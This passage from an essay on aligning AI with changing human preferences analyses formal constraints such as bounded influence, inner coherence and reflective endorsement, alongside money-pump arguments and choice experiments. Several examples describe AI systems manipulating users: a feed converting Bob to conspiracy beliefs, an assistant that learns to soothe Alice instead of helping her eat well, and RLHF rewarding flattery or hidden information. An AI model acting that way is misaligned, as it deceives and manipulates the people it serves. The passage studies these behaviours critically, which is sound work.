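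Carroll and colleagues also consider two more cautious rules. One forbids any departure from the course Bob's preferences would have taken without the AI, and the other allows only policies that every possible version of Bob accepts. In many of their examples, these rules permit only inaction.

Looking only one step ahead protects natural Bob, but it doesn't solve every problem. In another of their examples, users enjoy clickbait at first and then lose trust in the site. A system with a one-step horizon serves the clickbait because it doesn't count the later loss of trust. A longer horizon includes that loss, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A designer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore make it worthwhile for the system to convert Bob.

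The best argument that a cleverer formula would not avoid all these problems is a second example with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energised, and energised Diana scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. These numbers all match Bob's. Yet many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana, or would at least find her case much less clear. A formula that uses only the states, the scores and the effects of each action must treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong if they call for different treatment.

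The model arguably leaves out what makes the cases different, such as the fact that Bob ends up believing falsehoods and Diana doesn't. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends partly on how little the model includes. But a designer who adds the truth of Bob's beliefs to the model is making a normative choice that truth matters here, and she couldn't settle that just by looking at records of what people choose. Those records may not even show what kind of change has taken place. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), an empirical study of how people's moral preferences shift over time, found that alignment methods based on choices are poor at revealing how and why people change their minds.

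### Kanwal and Tran's model

Kanwal and Tran agree that some normative choice is unavoidable, and they try to bring it into the open by writing it down as a set of constraints. Their model describes the person and the interaction in more detail. At each time *t*, from 0 to some final time *T*, it contains:

- *x*ₜ, the state of the world, including the person's circumstances
- θₜ, her preferences at every layer
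- *b*ₜ, her beliefs about the world
- *a*ₜ, the AI's action
- *m*ₜ, the interaction design, meaning how the AI presents information, frames options and asks for input.

All five affect what comes next:

(*x*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | *x*ₜ, θₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Suppose it is seven in the evening and Alice's fridge is empty (*x*). She craves a burger but plans to eat better (θ), and she wrongly believes that the local salad bar has closed (*b*). Her assistant suggests a burger (*a*) on a screen that shows one large "order now" button and no nutritional information (*m*). By the next step she has eaten, her taste for burgers may be slightly stronger, and she still believes the salad bar has closed. The trajectory τ now includes the interaction design as well.

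θ is narrower here than in the Bob example, where it covered everything about Bob that affects his ratings, including his beliefs. Treating beliefs separately lets a designer object to what happens to Bob on the grounds that his new preferences rest on errors, without also objecting to what happens to Diana.

It is also useful to separate actions from interaction design, because the AI's learned policy determines the actions *a*, while designers and institutions determine the interaction design *m*. If Alice orders burgers mainly because of the large button, retraining the AI won't fix that. The distinction is hard to draw for a chatbot, though, because a sentence like "You've earned a treat" is both an action and a way of framing Alice's options. Kanwal and Tran expect that future systems will have to plan actions and interaction design together, which would also give the AI control over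 some of the framing.

The AI can't observe preferences or beliefs directly, so it has to infer them from what the person does and says. The way it asks can change the answer. In a classic experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. So an assistant that asks Alice what she wants is already influencing her to some extent.

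### Well-being as the target

Kanwal and Tran write *R*\*(τ) for the person's true well-being over the whole trajectory. The AI doesn't know this value, so it estimates it from behaviour, feedback and language, then looks for the policy with the highest expected estimate among those that meet certain constraints. It may not follow a forbidden policy, however much it expects that policy to improve the person's life. This is stricter than a penalty, which a large enough gain could outweigh.

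The target assumes a view of what is good for people. It combines "objective dimensions of human flourishing" with the satisfaction of the person's preferences, and these can conflict. Influenced Bob is satisfied, but he may be worse off for believing falsehoods. Defining *R*\* so that it scores his trajectory requires deciding how much his satisfaction counts, how much his false beliefs count against it, and whether natural Bob's objections still matter. Carroll and colleagues prove that once every possible trajectory has a fixed score, a problem with changing preferences becomes an ordinary problem with a fixed reward, provided that the AI keeps track of the history. *R*\* is a score of this kind, so defining well-being still requires choosing which preferences count.

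If manipulation is bad for people, then a manipulative policy already has a low *R*\*, and an AI that knew *R*\* would avoid it without any constraint. Constraints might still be needed for two reasons. One is that the AI has only an estimate of *R*\*, built from signals that it can influence, and constraints limit the damage when the estimate is wrong. The other is that some ways of changing people are wrong even when the change benefits them. Kanwal and Tran's case for constraints fits either reason. If the constraints only protect against errors, designers should relax them as the estimates improve, but not if manipulating people is wrong in itself.

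### Bounded influence

Bounded influence is the constraint that most directly addresses Bob's case. It compares the policy under consideration, π, with a baseline policy π₀. The distance between them at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

where E[θₜ | π] is the person's expected preference state at time *t* if the AI follows π, and *d* is some measure of distance. The constraint has two parts:

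- a cumulative budget: Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*
- a per-step cap: Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every time *t*.

In Bob's case, his natural state is 0, his influenced state is 1, and the baseline is to leave him alone. A system that shows him conspiracy theories is at distance 1 from the baseline at every step after the first. Any cap below 1 on that distance rules out showing him the theories, no matter how long the horizon is or how high his ratings are once he is influenced.

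Kanwal and Tran intend the budget to limit the total change and the cap to limit its speed, but the cap limits how far the person is from the baseline at each moment, not how far she moves from one moment to the next. Suppose Alice's taste for fast food is 8 on a ten-point scale and would stay at 8 under the baseline. Her assistant works with her for ten weeks, with a budget of 20 and a cap of 3.

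| How her taste changes | Largest distance | Total distance | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops from 8 to 5 overnight in week 1 | 3 | 30 | No |
| Drops from 8 to 5 overnight in week 5 | 3 | 18 | Yes |
| Falls by 0.3 a week until it reaches 5 in week 10 | 3 | 16.5 | Yes |

The sudden drop in week 5 is as fast as the one in week 1, but the constraint allows it because fewer weeks remain for distance to build up. An even later drop would add less distance, although it would still affect Alice after the ten weeks ended. A designer who wants to limit speed could cap each week-to-week change relative to the change under the baseline. She would also have to choose the final time *T* carefully, or keep counting distance after the interaction ends.

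A more serious flaw comes from comparing expected preference states. Suppose a news feed serves a large group of users whose political views would stay at 0 under the baseline. The feed pushes half of them up by 1 and the other half down by 1. The average is still 0, so Δ(*t*) is zero throughout, and the feed passes even with a budget of zero, although it has polarised all its users. The problem also arises with a single user. If an assistant has an even chance of making Alice obsessive about food or equally careless about it, her expected preference state may not change, even though her actual preferences are certain to differ from what they would otherwise have been.

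One repair is to compare whole distributions of preferences instead of averages, as Carroll and colleagues do. They say a policy influences someone if it changes the probability of any course that her cognitive states could take. This definition catches the polarising feed, because everyone ends at 0 under the baseline and nobody does under the feed. It would miss a feed that only reverses which users drift up and which drift down. If half would have drifted each way without the feed, the distribution stays the same, although every user ends up somewhere different than they would have otherwise. Detecting this requires comparing each person with what she would have become under the baseline, which nobody can observe. Researchers can at least estimate distributions, by randomly assigning people to different versions of a system.

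Even with these repairs, the constraint would measure only how much someone changes, not whether the change is for the better or how it was brought about. Talking Bob out of his conspiracy theories would use as much of the budget as talking him into them. A dietitian's arguments and hidden advertising would count equally if they shifted Alice's tastes by the same amount, although she might welcome the arguments and resent the advertising. Kanwal and Tran say that large or rapid shifts are a concern especially when they leave the person worse off, but the formula has no term for whether they do.

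### Compared with what?

This constraint depends on the choice of baseline. The natural choice is how the person's preferences would change if the AI did nothing, but inaction isn't always easy to identify. A news feed has to show something, so in their clickbait example Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default, while admitting that this is somewhat arbitrary. They think designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

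A designer cannot simply take a snapshot of someone's preferences on the first day, either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that values also change through cultural drift, from one generation to the next, and after abrupt changes in people's environment. Kanwal and Tran's baseline allows for this because it is a course of values over time. But someone has to forecast that course, and the forecast becomes harder to check as fewer people live without AI.

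Suppose a man with an opioid addiction talks to an AI assistant every day, and without it he would stay addicted. If the baseline is no AI involvement, an assistant that helps him lose the craving uses up its budget and may have to stop halfway, while one that leaves him as he is uses none. If the baseline is instead the course he would take in a good treatment programme, the assistant that leaves him as he is uses up its budget. The baseline is then a target, and a constraint meant to limit how much the AI changes him requires it to change him.

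For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. This makes sense, since a pupil whose interests never changed at school would have had a poor education. But one human tutor might leave a pupil with a love of mathematics and another with skill at passing exams. And if a human tutor would have persuaded a girl that engineering isn't for her, an AI tutor could do the same without using any of its budget.

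The hardest case is someone whose preferences formed under discrimination. A woman who grew up being told that ambition is unbecoming may sincerely not want a promotion she is offered. A baseline of no involvement protects this preference along with all her others. Kanwal and Tran concede that this baseline is insufficient where the existing course of someone's preferences encodes structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. They say intervention may then be necessary to preserve the person's agency.

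This concession seems right, but it requires somebody to decide which preferences encode harm, and the woman may reasonably resent the suggestion that hers do. The baseline could be the preferences she would have had without the discrimination, but so much else in her life would have been different that there may be no fact about what those would be. A more modest option is to exempt changes that the person asks for. That would help an addict who wants to quit, and it would respect people's preferences about how their preferences change. But it would do nothing for the woman who sees no problem, and it would give a manipulative system a reason to induce the request before making the change.

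### The ban on manipulation in European law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The draft provision that Franklin and colleagues cited concerned subliminal techniques, and the final text added manipulative and deceptive ones.

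The Article 5 ban depends on the method and the harm, while bounded influence depends on the amount of change, so each covers cases the other misses. An assistant that tricks Alice into one disastrous investment could fall under the ban even if her preferences don't change. Bounded influence wouldn't apply, because it restricts only changes in what she wants. A feed that makes her much more materialistic over five years, by openly showing her things she enjoys looking at, could exceed any reasonable influence budget. But the ban probably wouldn't cover it unless a court found the technique manipulative and the harm significant.

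Article 5 also needs a baseline, since it refers to what people would otherwise have decided. That baseline is easier to work out for one decision than for the whole course of someone's preferences. But because the ban focuses on single decisions, it does little to address slow changes that nobody brings about by deception, which are Kanwal and Tran's main concern.

### Keeping options open

The last of the five constraints, empowerment under uncertainty, requires an AI to preserve a person's ability to shape her own future when it is unsure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran also apply it when her preferences conflict or are unstable, because the AI might otherwise commit strongly to a mistaken guess.

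They don't give a formula for this, but they point to a common measure of empowerment that uses the mutual information between an agent's actions and the outcomes. Roughly, this is how much one can tell about the outcome from the agent's action. If Alice has four equally likely choices that lead to four different meals, the mutual information is two bits. If all four choices lead to the same burger, it is zero, because her choice makes no difference.

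Kanwal and Tran add that an AI must preserve Alice's ability to change her mind and to learn, as well as what she can bring about in the world. An AI could leave every restaurant open to her and still narrow her future by making her unable to imagine wanting anything but burgers. This addition is important, but it makes empowerment much harder to measure. Even the simpler version has odd results. A menu of sixteen nearly identical burgers could score four bits, twice as much as a menu of four very different meals.

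Preserving options can also conflict with what people want. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, Alice would rather have no burgers on the menu, and in the social media experiment, most people who could limit their own app use did so. An assistant that kept every option open because it was unsure what Alice wanted would work against this self-control. One could reply that binding herself is one way Alice shapes her future, so an empowering assistant should help her do it. That seems right to me only if "empowerment" means something other than the number of outcomes she can reach, and without a formula it is unclear what it does mean.

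### What the model leaves open

Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch, and they are frank about what is missing. A designer who wanted to build it would still have to decide:

- how to divide a person's preferences into layers
- how to measure conflict between layers, dissatisfaction in hindsight and the distance between two preference states
- how much conflict and dissatisfaction to tolerate, and how large the influence budget and the cap should be
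- which baseline to use
- how to estimate factual error in someone's beliefs.

They describe each of these as an open research question that involves empirical assumptions and normative commitments. These decisions largely determine what the constraints require in practice. Bounded influence permits everything if the budget and cap are large enough, and forbids any measurable departure from the baseline if both are zero.

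The model also has no rule for cases where no policy satisfies every constraint. If Alice's craving already conflicts strongly with her health plan, bringing the conflict within its limit might require changing her preferences more than bounded influence allows. The designer would then have to choose which limit to relax.

Kanwal and Tran propose that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A system whose effects are small and temporary, as a recipe search engine's might be, could use a simpler model of its users. Alice's assistant, which talks to her every day and adapts to what she tells it, would need a fuller one.

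## Coherence

The inner-coherence constraint limits how far a person's layers of preference may conflict. Few people want to be incoherent, but "coherence" can mean several things, and the most famous argument for it supports a kind that has little to do with layers.

| Kind of coherence | How Alice might lack it | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency within one ranking | She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | Somebody could exploit her |
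| Agreement between layers | Her cravings favour the burger and her values favour the salad | Inner conflict is unpleasant and costly |
| Stability over time | She orders a salad a week ahead and wants a burger when it arrives | Plans are little use if she keeps dropping them |

Alice's cravings and her values can each rank meals consistently and still favor different dinners. If all her layers switched from salads to burgers every evening, the layers would always match, but her preferences would be unstable over time.

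### Measuring disagreement between layers

Kanwal and Tran assign a number *D*(*t*) to the disagreement between a person's layers at time *t*. It depends on her situation and beliefs as well as her preferences, because her layers may agree about breakfast and clash over dinner. The constraint applies to the total over a whole trajectory:

*D*(0) + γ*D*(1) + γ²*D*(2) + … + γᵀ*D*(*T*) ≤ ε

Here ε is the most conflict the designer will tolerate, and γ is a number greater than 0 and at most 1. If γ is below 1, later conflict counts less.

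They suggest several ways to calculate *D*. One applies if each layer implies a probability of choosing each option, as though that layer alone made the decision. The designer can then use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q* with average *M* is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*(*M*) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The divergence is zero if the two layers give identical probabilities and one bit if they never choose the same thing.

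Suppose Alice is choosing between a burger and a salad. Her want layer assigns the burger a probability of 0.9 and her value layer assigns it 0.2, for an average of 0.55. The entropy is 0.469 bits for the want layer, 0.722 for the value layer and 0.993 for the average. The divergence is the entropy of the average minus half of each layer's entropy, or 0.993 − 0.235 − 0.361 ≈ 0.40 bits. Over ten such dinners, the total is about 4.0 if γ is 1 and about 2.6 if γ is 0.9. If ε is 3, whether Alice's assistant has broken the rule depends on γ.

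Kanwal and Tran describe ε as the amount of disagreement that the system may induce, but the formula counts all of Alice's conflict, including any she had before she met the assistant. An assistant that only read out recipes could therefore exceed the limit without causing any conflict. Subtracting the conflict she would have had under a baseline would fix this, but would require choosing one.

A more serious problem is that there are several ways to bring the number down.

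| What changes | Wants choose burger | Values choose burger | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Her wants come to match her values | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Her values come to match her wants | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| They meet in the middle | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

An assistant that persuades Alice to stop caring about her health scores the same on this measure as one that helps her enjoy salads. Kanwal and Tran clearly don't regard the two as equally good. In their example, a man works to support his family until the work starts to undermine family life, and they suggest he may need to revise his work goal so that it serves his commitment to his family again. But the formula doesn't include this preference for the higher layer. Nor do the other measures they propose, such as the distance between two layers' utilities or the number of pairs of options that two layers rank in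 opposite orders. The distance between Alice's wants and her values, for example, is the same whichever layer is treated as the higher one.

A designer could break the symmetry by comparing Alice's wants with the values she held on the first day, so that changing her values would not improve the match. But this assumes that the higher layer has priority, and the cases of Huckleberry Finn and the person with an eating disorder give reason to doubt that it always should.

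### The fanatic and the person who has given up

Suppose the leaders of an extremist group tell a member to cut off his family. Going by his convictions, he would do it with probability 0.9, and going by his affection for them, with probability 0.2. His divergence is 0.40, the same as Alice's. An AI could bring it to zero by dulling his affection, which would leave him a fanatic without doubts. If he were already in that state, an AI that revived his affection would push the divergence back towards 0.40, and this would count against the AI. Yet it is hard to see how he could leave the group without a period in which his layers disagreed.

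Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes a less obvious version of the problem. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what is available without the person intending it. He contrasts them with desires that someone has deliberately reshaped. Suppose a woman wanted to go to university but her family would not allow it. Over the years, she stops wanting to go and comes to believe that study is not for people like her. Her wants and her values now agree. An assistant that never mentions a scholarship keeps the divergence between them at zero, while one that tells her about it may revive the old ambition without changing the belief, which would increase the divergence.

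Kanwal and Tran accept that preferences shaped by discrimination may call for intervention, but their coherence constraint gives an AI a reason to leave such preferences alone. Still, not all adaptation is damage. Someone who can no longer walk may stop caring about running and build a good life around other things, and it would be cruel for an assistant to keep reviving the old wish. This person probably differs from the woman who gave up on university in how their preferences changed and what they could still do. A measure of how well each person's layers agree today captures neither difference.

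Other constraints might exclude some of these cases. If the extremist's convictions rest on lies, for example, epistemic integrity may rule out an AI that strengthens them, but the coherence constraint has not helped.

The best reason to want agreement between layers seems to be that conflict is painful. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, resisting the burger lowers Alice's utility by 5 even though she eats the salad. That is a reason to reduce conflict when nothing else is at stake, but it applies equally to every row of zeros in the table. Some conflicts are also worth having, such as Huck's, which was very unpleasant but without which Jim might have lost his freedom.

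### The money pump

The usual argument that rationality requires coherence concerns consistency within a single ranking. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a careful version. Suppose Alice can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three, and in those cases she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three. Call the cups with one, two and three lumps A, B and C. Alice prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

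In the simplest version of the argument, she starts with A and a trader offers her three swaps in turn: C for A, then B for C, then A for B plus a penny. She prefers each offer to what she has, so she accepts all three and ends up with her original cup and one penny less.

This version fails if Alice knows all the offers in advance and can look ahead. She can see that if she held B, she would pay the penny to get A. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave her with A minus a penny, which she likes less than C. So she swaps A for C and stops there, paying nothing.

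Gustafsson replies with a different series of offers, in which looking ahead traps Alice. She holds A, and the trader first offers to let her keep it for a penny. If she declines, he offers her B in exchange for A, and if she declines that too, C in exchange for A. The dealing ends as soon as she accepts an offer. She reasons backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines | What she does |
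|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accepts, because she prefers C to A |
| Second: B for A | B | C, from the third offer | Accepts, because she prefers B to C |
| First: A for a penny | A minus a penny | B, from the second offer | Accepts, because she prefers A to B by more than a penny |

Alice pays the penny, although she could have kept A for nothing by declining every offer. The argument that her preferences are irrational relies on these premises:

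- She prefers A to B by some margin, so there is a price she would pay to have A and not B.
- Her preferences stay the same throughout.
- She knows every offer in advance, so the trader isn't taking advantage of her ignorance.
- What she should choose at any point depends only on what she can still get.
- She chooses rationally and trusts herself to keep doing so, at least at points she can reach without an irrational choice.
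- If an otherwise rational person pays for something she could have kept for free, the fault lies in her preferences.

### Ways to resist the argument

Gustafsson rejects the obvious advice to Alice, which is to decide at the start to refuse all three offers and then stick to that decision, because it violates the premise that only what she can still get matters. When the third offer comes, she prefers C to A, and her earlier decision doesn't change what she can get. But on Bratman's account, which best explained why Alice's first request to her assistant carries weight, a policy she adopted earlier has authority over what she wants tonight. Anyone who accepts that account has some reason to doubt the premise, and therefore the argument.

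Alice might also say that paying a penny for A when she could have had it for free is worse than just having A and being a penny poorer, and that she prefers B to paying for A in this way. Gustafsson answers that if people could redescribe outcomes however they liked, no series of choices would count as irrational. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. This rule seems sensible, but applying it requires already knowing which differences a rational person may care about.

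Some people avoid cycles because they have no preference between certain options. Alice may be unable to rank a quiet job near her family against an exciting one abroad. She isn't indifferent, since adding a small pay rise to the quiet job would not make her prefer it. A trader could still try to exploit her by getting her to swap the quiet job with the pay rise for the job abroad, and then swap that for the quiet job without the rise. But her preferences don't require her to accept either swap, and she can avoid the loss by never taking an option worse than one she has already given up.

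Gustafsson thinks there is nevertheless a compelling money-pump argument against incomplete preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues disagree in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They hold that rationality doesn't require a person's preferences to fit into one overall utility function, and that designers could build AI systems whose preferences are only locally coherent. If they are right, an assistant shouldn't treat every gap in Alice's preferences as something to fill.

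Niko Kolodny raises a more basic doubt in *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008) and earlier papers. He asks whether the fact that a change would make someone more coherent is, in itself, any reason to make it, and he thinks it isn't. When a person's attitudes clash, usually at least one of them lacks good support, and that is a reason to give up that one. If Alice has good reason to protect her health, then she has the same reason after her values come round to burgers. Incoherence would then be a useful warning sign, but one that an assistant could switch off without fixing anything. The money pump gives a partial answer to Kolodny, since losing money is bad. But it is a reason to avoid being exploited, and Alice might manage that by staying away from traders. (Some philosophers reply instead that a degree of coherence is part of what it takes to be an agent at all.)

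### Why money pumps don't reach the layers

Even if every premise holds, the argument does not show that Alice's cravings should agree with her values. Neither ranking contains a cycle, and if she always acts on a single compromise between them, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, her choices won't contain one either, however much the rankings differ. Her layers could also be identical and still be irrational by Gustafsson's standard, if each contained the same cycle.

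A trader could exploit Alice if her layers took turns determining her choices. She might pay to swap a salad for a burger when hungry, then pay to swap back when she remembered her plan. But the preference she acts on would then change between trades, and Gustafsson's argument requires it to stay fixed. The loss gives her a reason to want more stability, which she could get either by always following her plan or by always following her cravings.

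The argument does affect how a designer may combine layers. Suppose an assistant lets three of Alice's rankings vote on every pair of meals:

| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Burger | Pizza | Salad |
| Price | Pizza | Salad | Burger |
| Health | Salad | Burger | Pizza |

The burger beats the pizza by two votes to one, the pizza beats the salad, and the salad beats the burger. Each of the three rankings is consistent, but majority voting combines them into a cycle, and an assistant that traded on Alice's behalf by this rule could lose her money. A better rule for combining the rankings would fix this without requiring them to agree.

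### Which of two inconsistent choices is the mistake?

Economists face a similar problem when people make inconsistent choices. They often treat some of the choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly, and use that to judge her welfare. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who do this picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. These economists take the inner agent's preferences to be the person's real ones, but say nothing about the psychology that would produce them.

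In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. The difference between selling a mug and choosing one hardly seems to justify valuing it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even for delivery at the same time of day. The time of ordering is a poor reason to want an unhealthy snack next week, but that doesn't show that a healthy one is the right choice.

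Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easy. If two suppliers sell identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake, because we can judge her choice by a standard that doesn't depend on how she sees it. We have no such standard for Alice's choice of dinner, unless health is the only thing that matters.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends the economists by arguing that they can appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, without supposing that anyone has a rational agent inside her. This looks like a good answer to the psychological complaint, but it doesn't obviously help with the mug, because the student's attitudes would fit together at either price.

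There may also be no settled preference to find. In *Defining the ways human values are messy*, Armstrong (2018) distinguishes contradictory values, where someone holds firm opinions that conflict, from underdefined ones, where she has no strong opinion and her answer depends on how the question is worded. One of his examples of contradiction is enjoying food while wanting to be thin. The price of the mug looks more like a case of underdefined values. Armstrong draws no sharp line between the two, since underdefined values become contradictory as the opinions behind them grow firmer. An assistant that presses Alice for definite answers might therefore create the conflict it was trying to measure.

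Armstrong has also argued that people's meta-preferences determine what counts as consistent. Someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose repeatedly pays to travel in a circle. He would be a money pump if he cared only about which city he was in, but he wants to be in different cities at different times and is happy with that. Similarly, the assistant has a conflict to reduce if Alice thinks of a burger on Saturday as a lapse, but not if she thinks of it as part of the life she wants. Her cravings, her behaviour and the 0.40 bits might be the same in both cases.

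This fills the gap in Gustafsson's rule about redescribing outcomes, because it lets the person herself decide which differences matter. It also makes consistency a much weaker requirement, since she can meet it by approving of whatever she does. It doesn't resolve cases where her meta-preferences conflict with each other.

### Do people want to be coherent?

If consistency depends partly on what people want for themselves, it makes sense to ask them what they want. Much of the evidence concerns the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage defended. Under this principle, if two options give the same result in some situation, that situation should not affect the choice between them.

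In a lottery with 100 tickets, the safe option pays $500,000 on every ticket. The risky option pays $2,500,000 on ten tickets, nothing on one, and $500,000 on the other 89. A second lottery differs only in that both options pay nothing on those 89 tickets. By Savage's principle, anyone who prefers the safe option in the first lottery should also prefer it in the second, but many people switch to the risky one. The economist Maurice Allais thought this reasonable, because the safe option guarantees a fortune only in the first lottery. Savage also switched at first, but he later reversed his choice and said that he had corrected an error.

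In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind. Those who had broken the principle then read an argument for it, those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's view, and everyone chose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, note that later experiments with real payments support this result. In one experiment with 147 participants, 41 percent broke the principle before reading the arguments and 41 percent afterwards, but many participants had switched. Of the 60 who had broken it, 32 adopted Savage's view, while 33 of the 87 who had followed it began to break it. If the researchers had presented only Savage's side, they would have seen a marked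 shift towards consistency.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used coloured circles to explain six rules of rational choice to participants, including transitivity (if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C). For each rule, participants then decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They picked the rules about 85 percent of the time, but picked deliberately silly versions, such as choosing C over A in the same situation, only about 10 percent of the time, so they were not just agreeing with everything.

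Next, the participants chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Those who had picked a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. The experimenters then showed each participant any conflict between a rule she had picked and her choices, and let her change either, both or neither. In 47 percent of cases, participants changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13 percent they gave up the rule, and in just over a third they left the conflict as it was.

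Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though they warn against generalising. Two papers from 2026 suggest they were right to be cautious. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time, comparing how often people revised choices that broke each sensible rule and its silly counterpart. They found a robust difference for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. The effect for the second rule was smaller but held up in a new experiment with 451 people. Bayle and colleagues think the other rules may be too complex for people to notice when they have broken them.

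Herweg and colleagues changed the design by leaving out the silly rules, which might have made the sensible ones look better by comparison, and by displaying the lotteries so that participants could easily compare what each would pay on every draw. They also let everyone reconsider all their choices, including those that broke no rule they had picked. Support for the rules now ranged from about 40 percent to above 80 percent. Of the violations they could clearly classify, roughly 70 percent were intentional, meaning that the participant kept breaking the rule and ended up not endorsing it.

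Regret could explain some of this. In one of their examples, a lottery has slightly better odds overall, but in a fifth of the draws it pays nothing when the alternative would have paid €30. Someone who dreads finding that out has an understandable reason to take the worse odds. The result is still a problem for money-pump arguments, because intentional violations outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity.

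Experiments like these can't show whether a rule is correct. Most people might reject a correct rule because they misunderstand it, or accept an incorrect one because it sounds logical. But the experiments can support a modest practice. If Alice has told her assistant that she wants her choices to follow some rule, and she is about to break it, the assistant has good reason to point this out and let her decide what to change. A finding that most people want to follow a rule gives the assistant much less reason to enforce it on someone who doesn't.

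The last stage of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment comes close to testing how people settle conflicts between layers, although they were not studying layers. Participants who had picked a rule and then broken it faced a conflict between a general principle and their particular choices. Those who resolved it by changing only one of the two usually changed their choices. This gives some support to Kanwal and Tran's view that such conflicts should normally be resolved by changing the lower layer, at least when the stakes are a few dollars. But some participants left the conflict in place even though they had seen it and could have removed it on the spot. A strict limit on conflict between layers would require an assistant to keep working on conflicts that its users may have decided to accept.

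## Reflective endorsement, now and in hindsight

Alice may accept that she craves burgers while planning to eat salads, and still look back in a year and wish she had lived differently. Kanwal and Tran's second constraint, reflective endorsement, concerns this later judgment. They include it because people often regret what satisfied them at the time, and are often glad of things that felt like sacrifices.

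A person can approve of a preference or of a whole course of events, and can do either in advance or afterwards.

| | Approving of a preference | Approving of a course of events |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of choice | Alice is glad that she cares about her health | She likes the plan of having her assistant refuse junk food |
| Afterwards | She is glad to have lost her taste for burgers | She is glad of how the year went, refusals included |

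Suppose the assistant stopped Alice from wanting burgers by inventing stories about filthy kitchens. She might be glad that she no longer wants them but furious that the assistant lied to her. Frankfurt's theory mostly concerns whether a person approves of her desires now. Kanwal and Tran ask whether she approves afterwards of everything that happened, including what the AI did.

### Judging from the end

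Their constraint has the form

*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is the trajectory, θ_T is the person's preference state at the final time *T*, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. This *D* measures dissatisfaction in hindsight, not conflict between layers. It is high if the person, judging by her final preferences, would rather have had some readily available alternative. Alice could be miserable about a year of illness and still have a low *D*, because nothing the assistant could have done would have made the year better.

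Much depends on when the period ends. If the assistant refuses Alice a burger on Friday, she may resent it on Saturday and be grateful after her blood test in March. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this. They chose a single end date for simplicity, but mention that a designer could instead require approval throughout a window or give less weight to distant regret. The designer must also decide how to find out whether Alice is dissatisfied, which parts of the past count as revisable, and what to do if her layers disagree at time *T*.

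None of these choices removes the main difficulty, which Carroll and colleagues show in their harder version of the Alice case. In it, the developers train Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and she is truly satisfied. The Alice who first asked for help would be horrified and would call what the assistant did manipulation.

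Reflective endorsement could even require this. Suppose dissatisfaction runs from 0 to 10 and the limit is 2. If the assistant keeps encouraging Alice, she ends the year healthier but tired of being nagged, with a dissatisfaction of 3. If it soothes her, her dissatisfaction is 0. The constraint therefore rules out the help she asked for, while still permitting the soothing she would have hated.

The constraint is closely related to a rule that scores every step by the preferences the person ends up with, which Carroll and colleagues call "carte blanche" for influence. They think the standard way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, resembles this rule. People compare a model's answers after reading them, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Unless developers take precautions, this can reward a model for winning approval by flattering people,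 sounding authoritative or hiding information.

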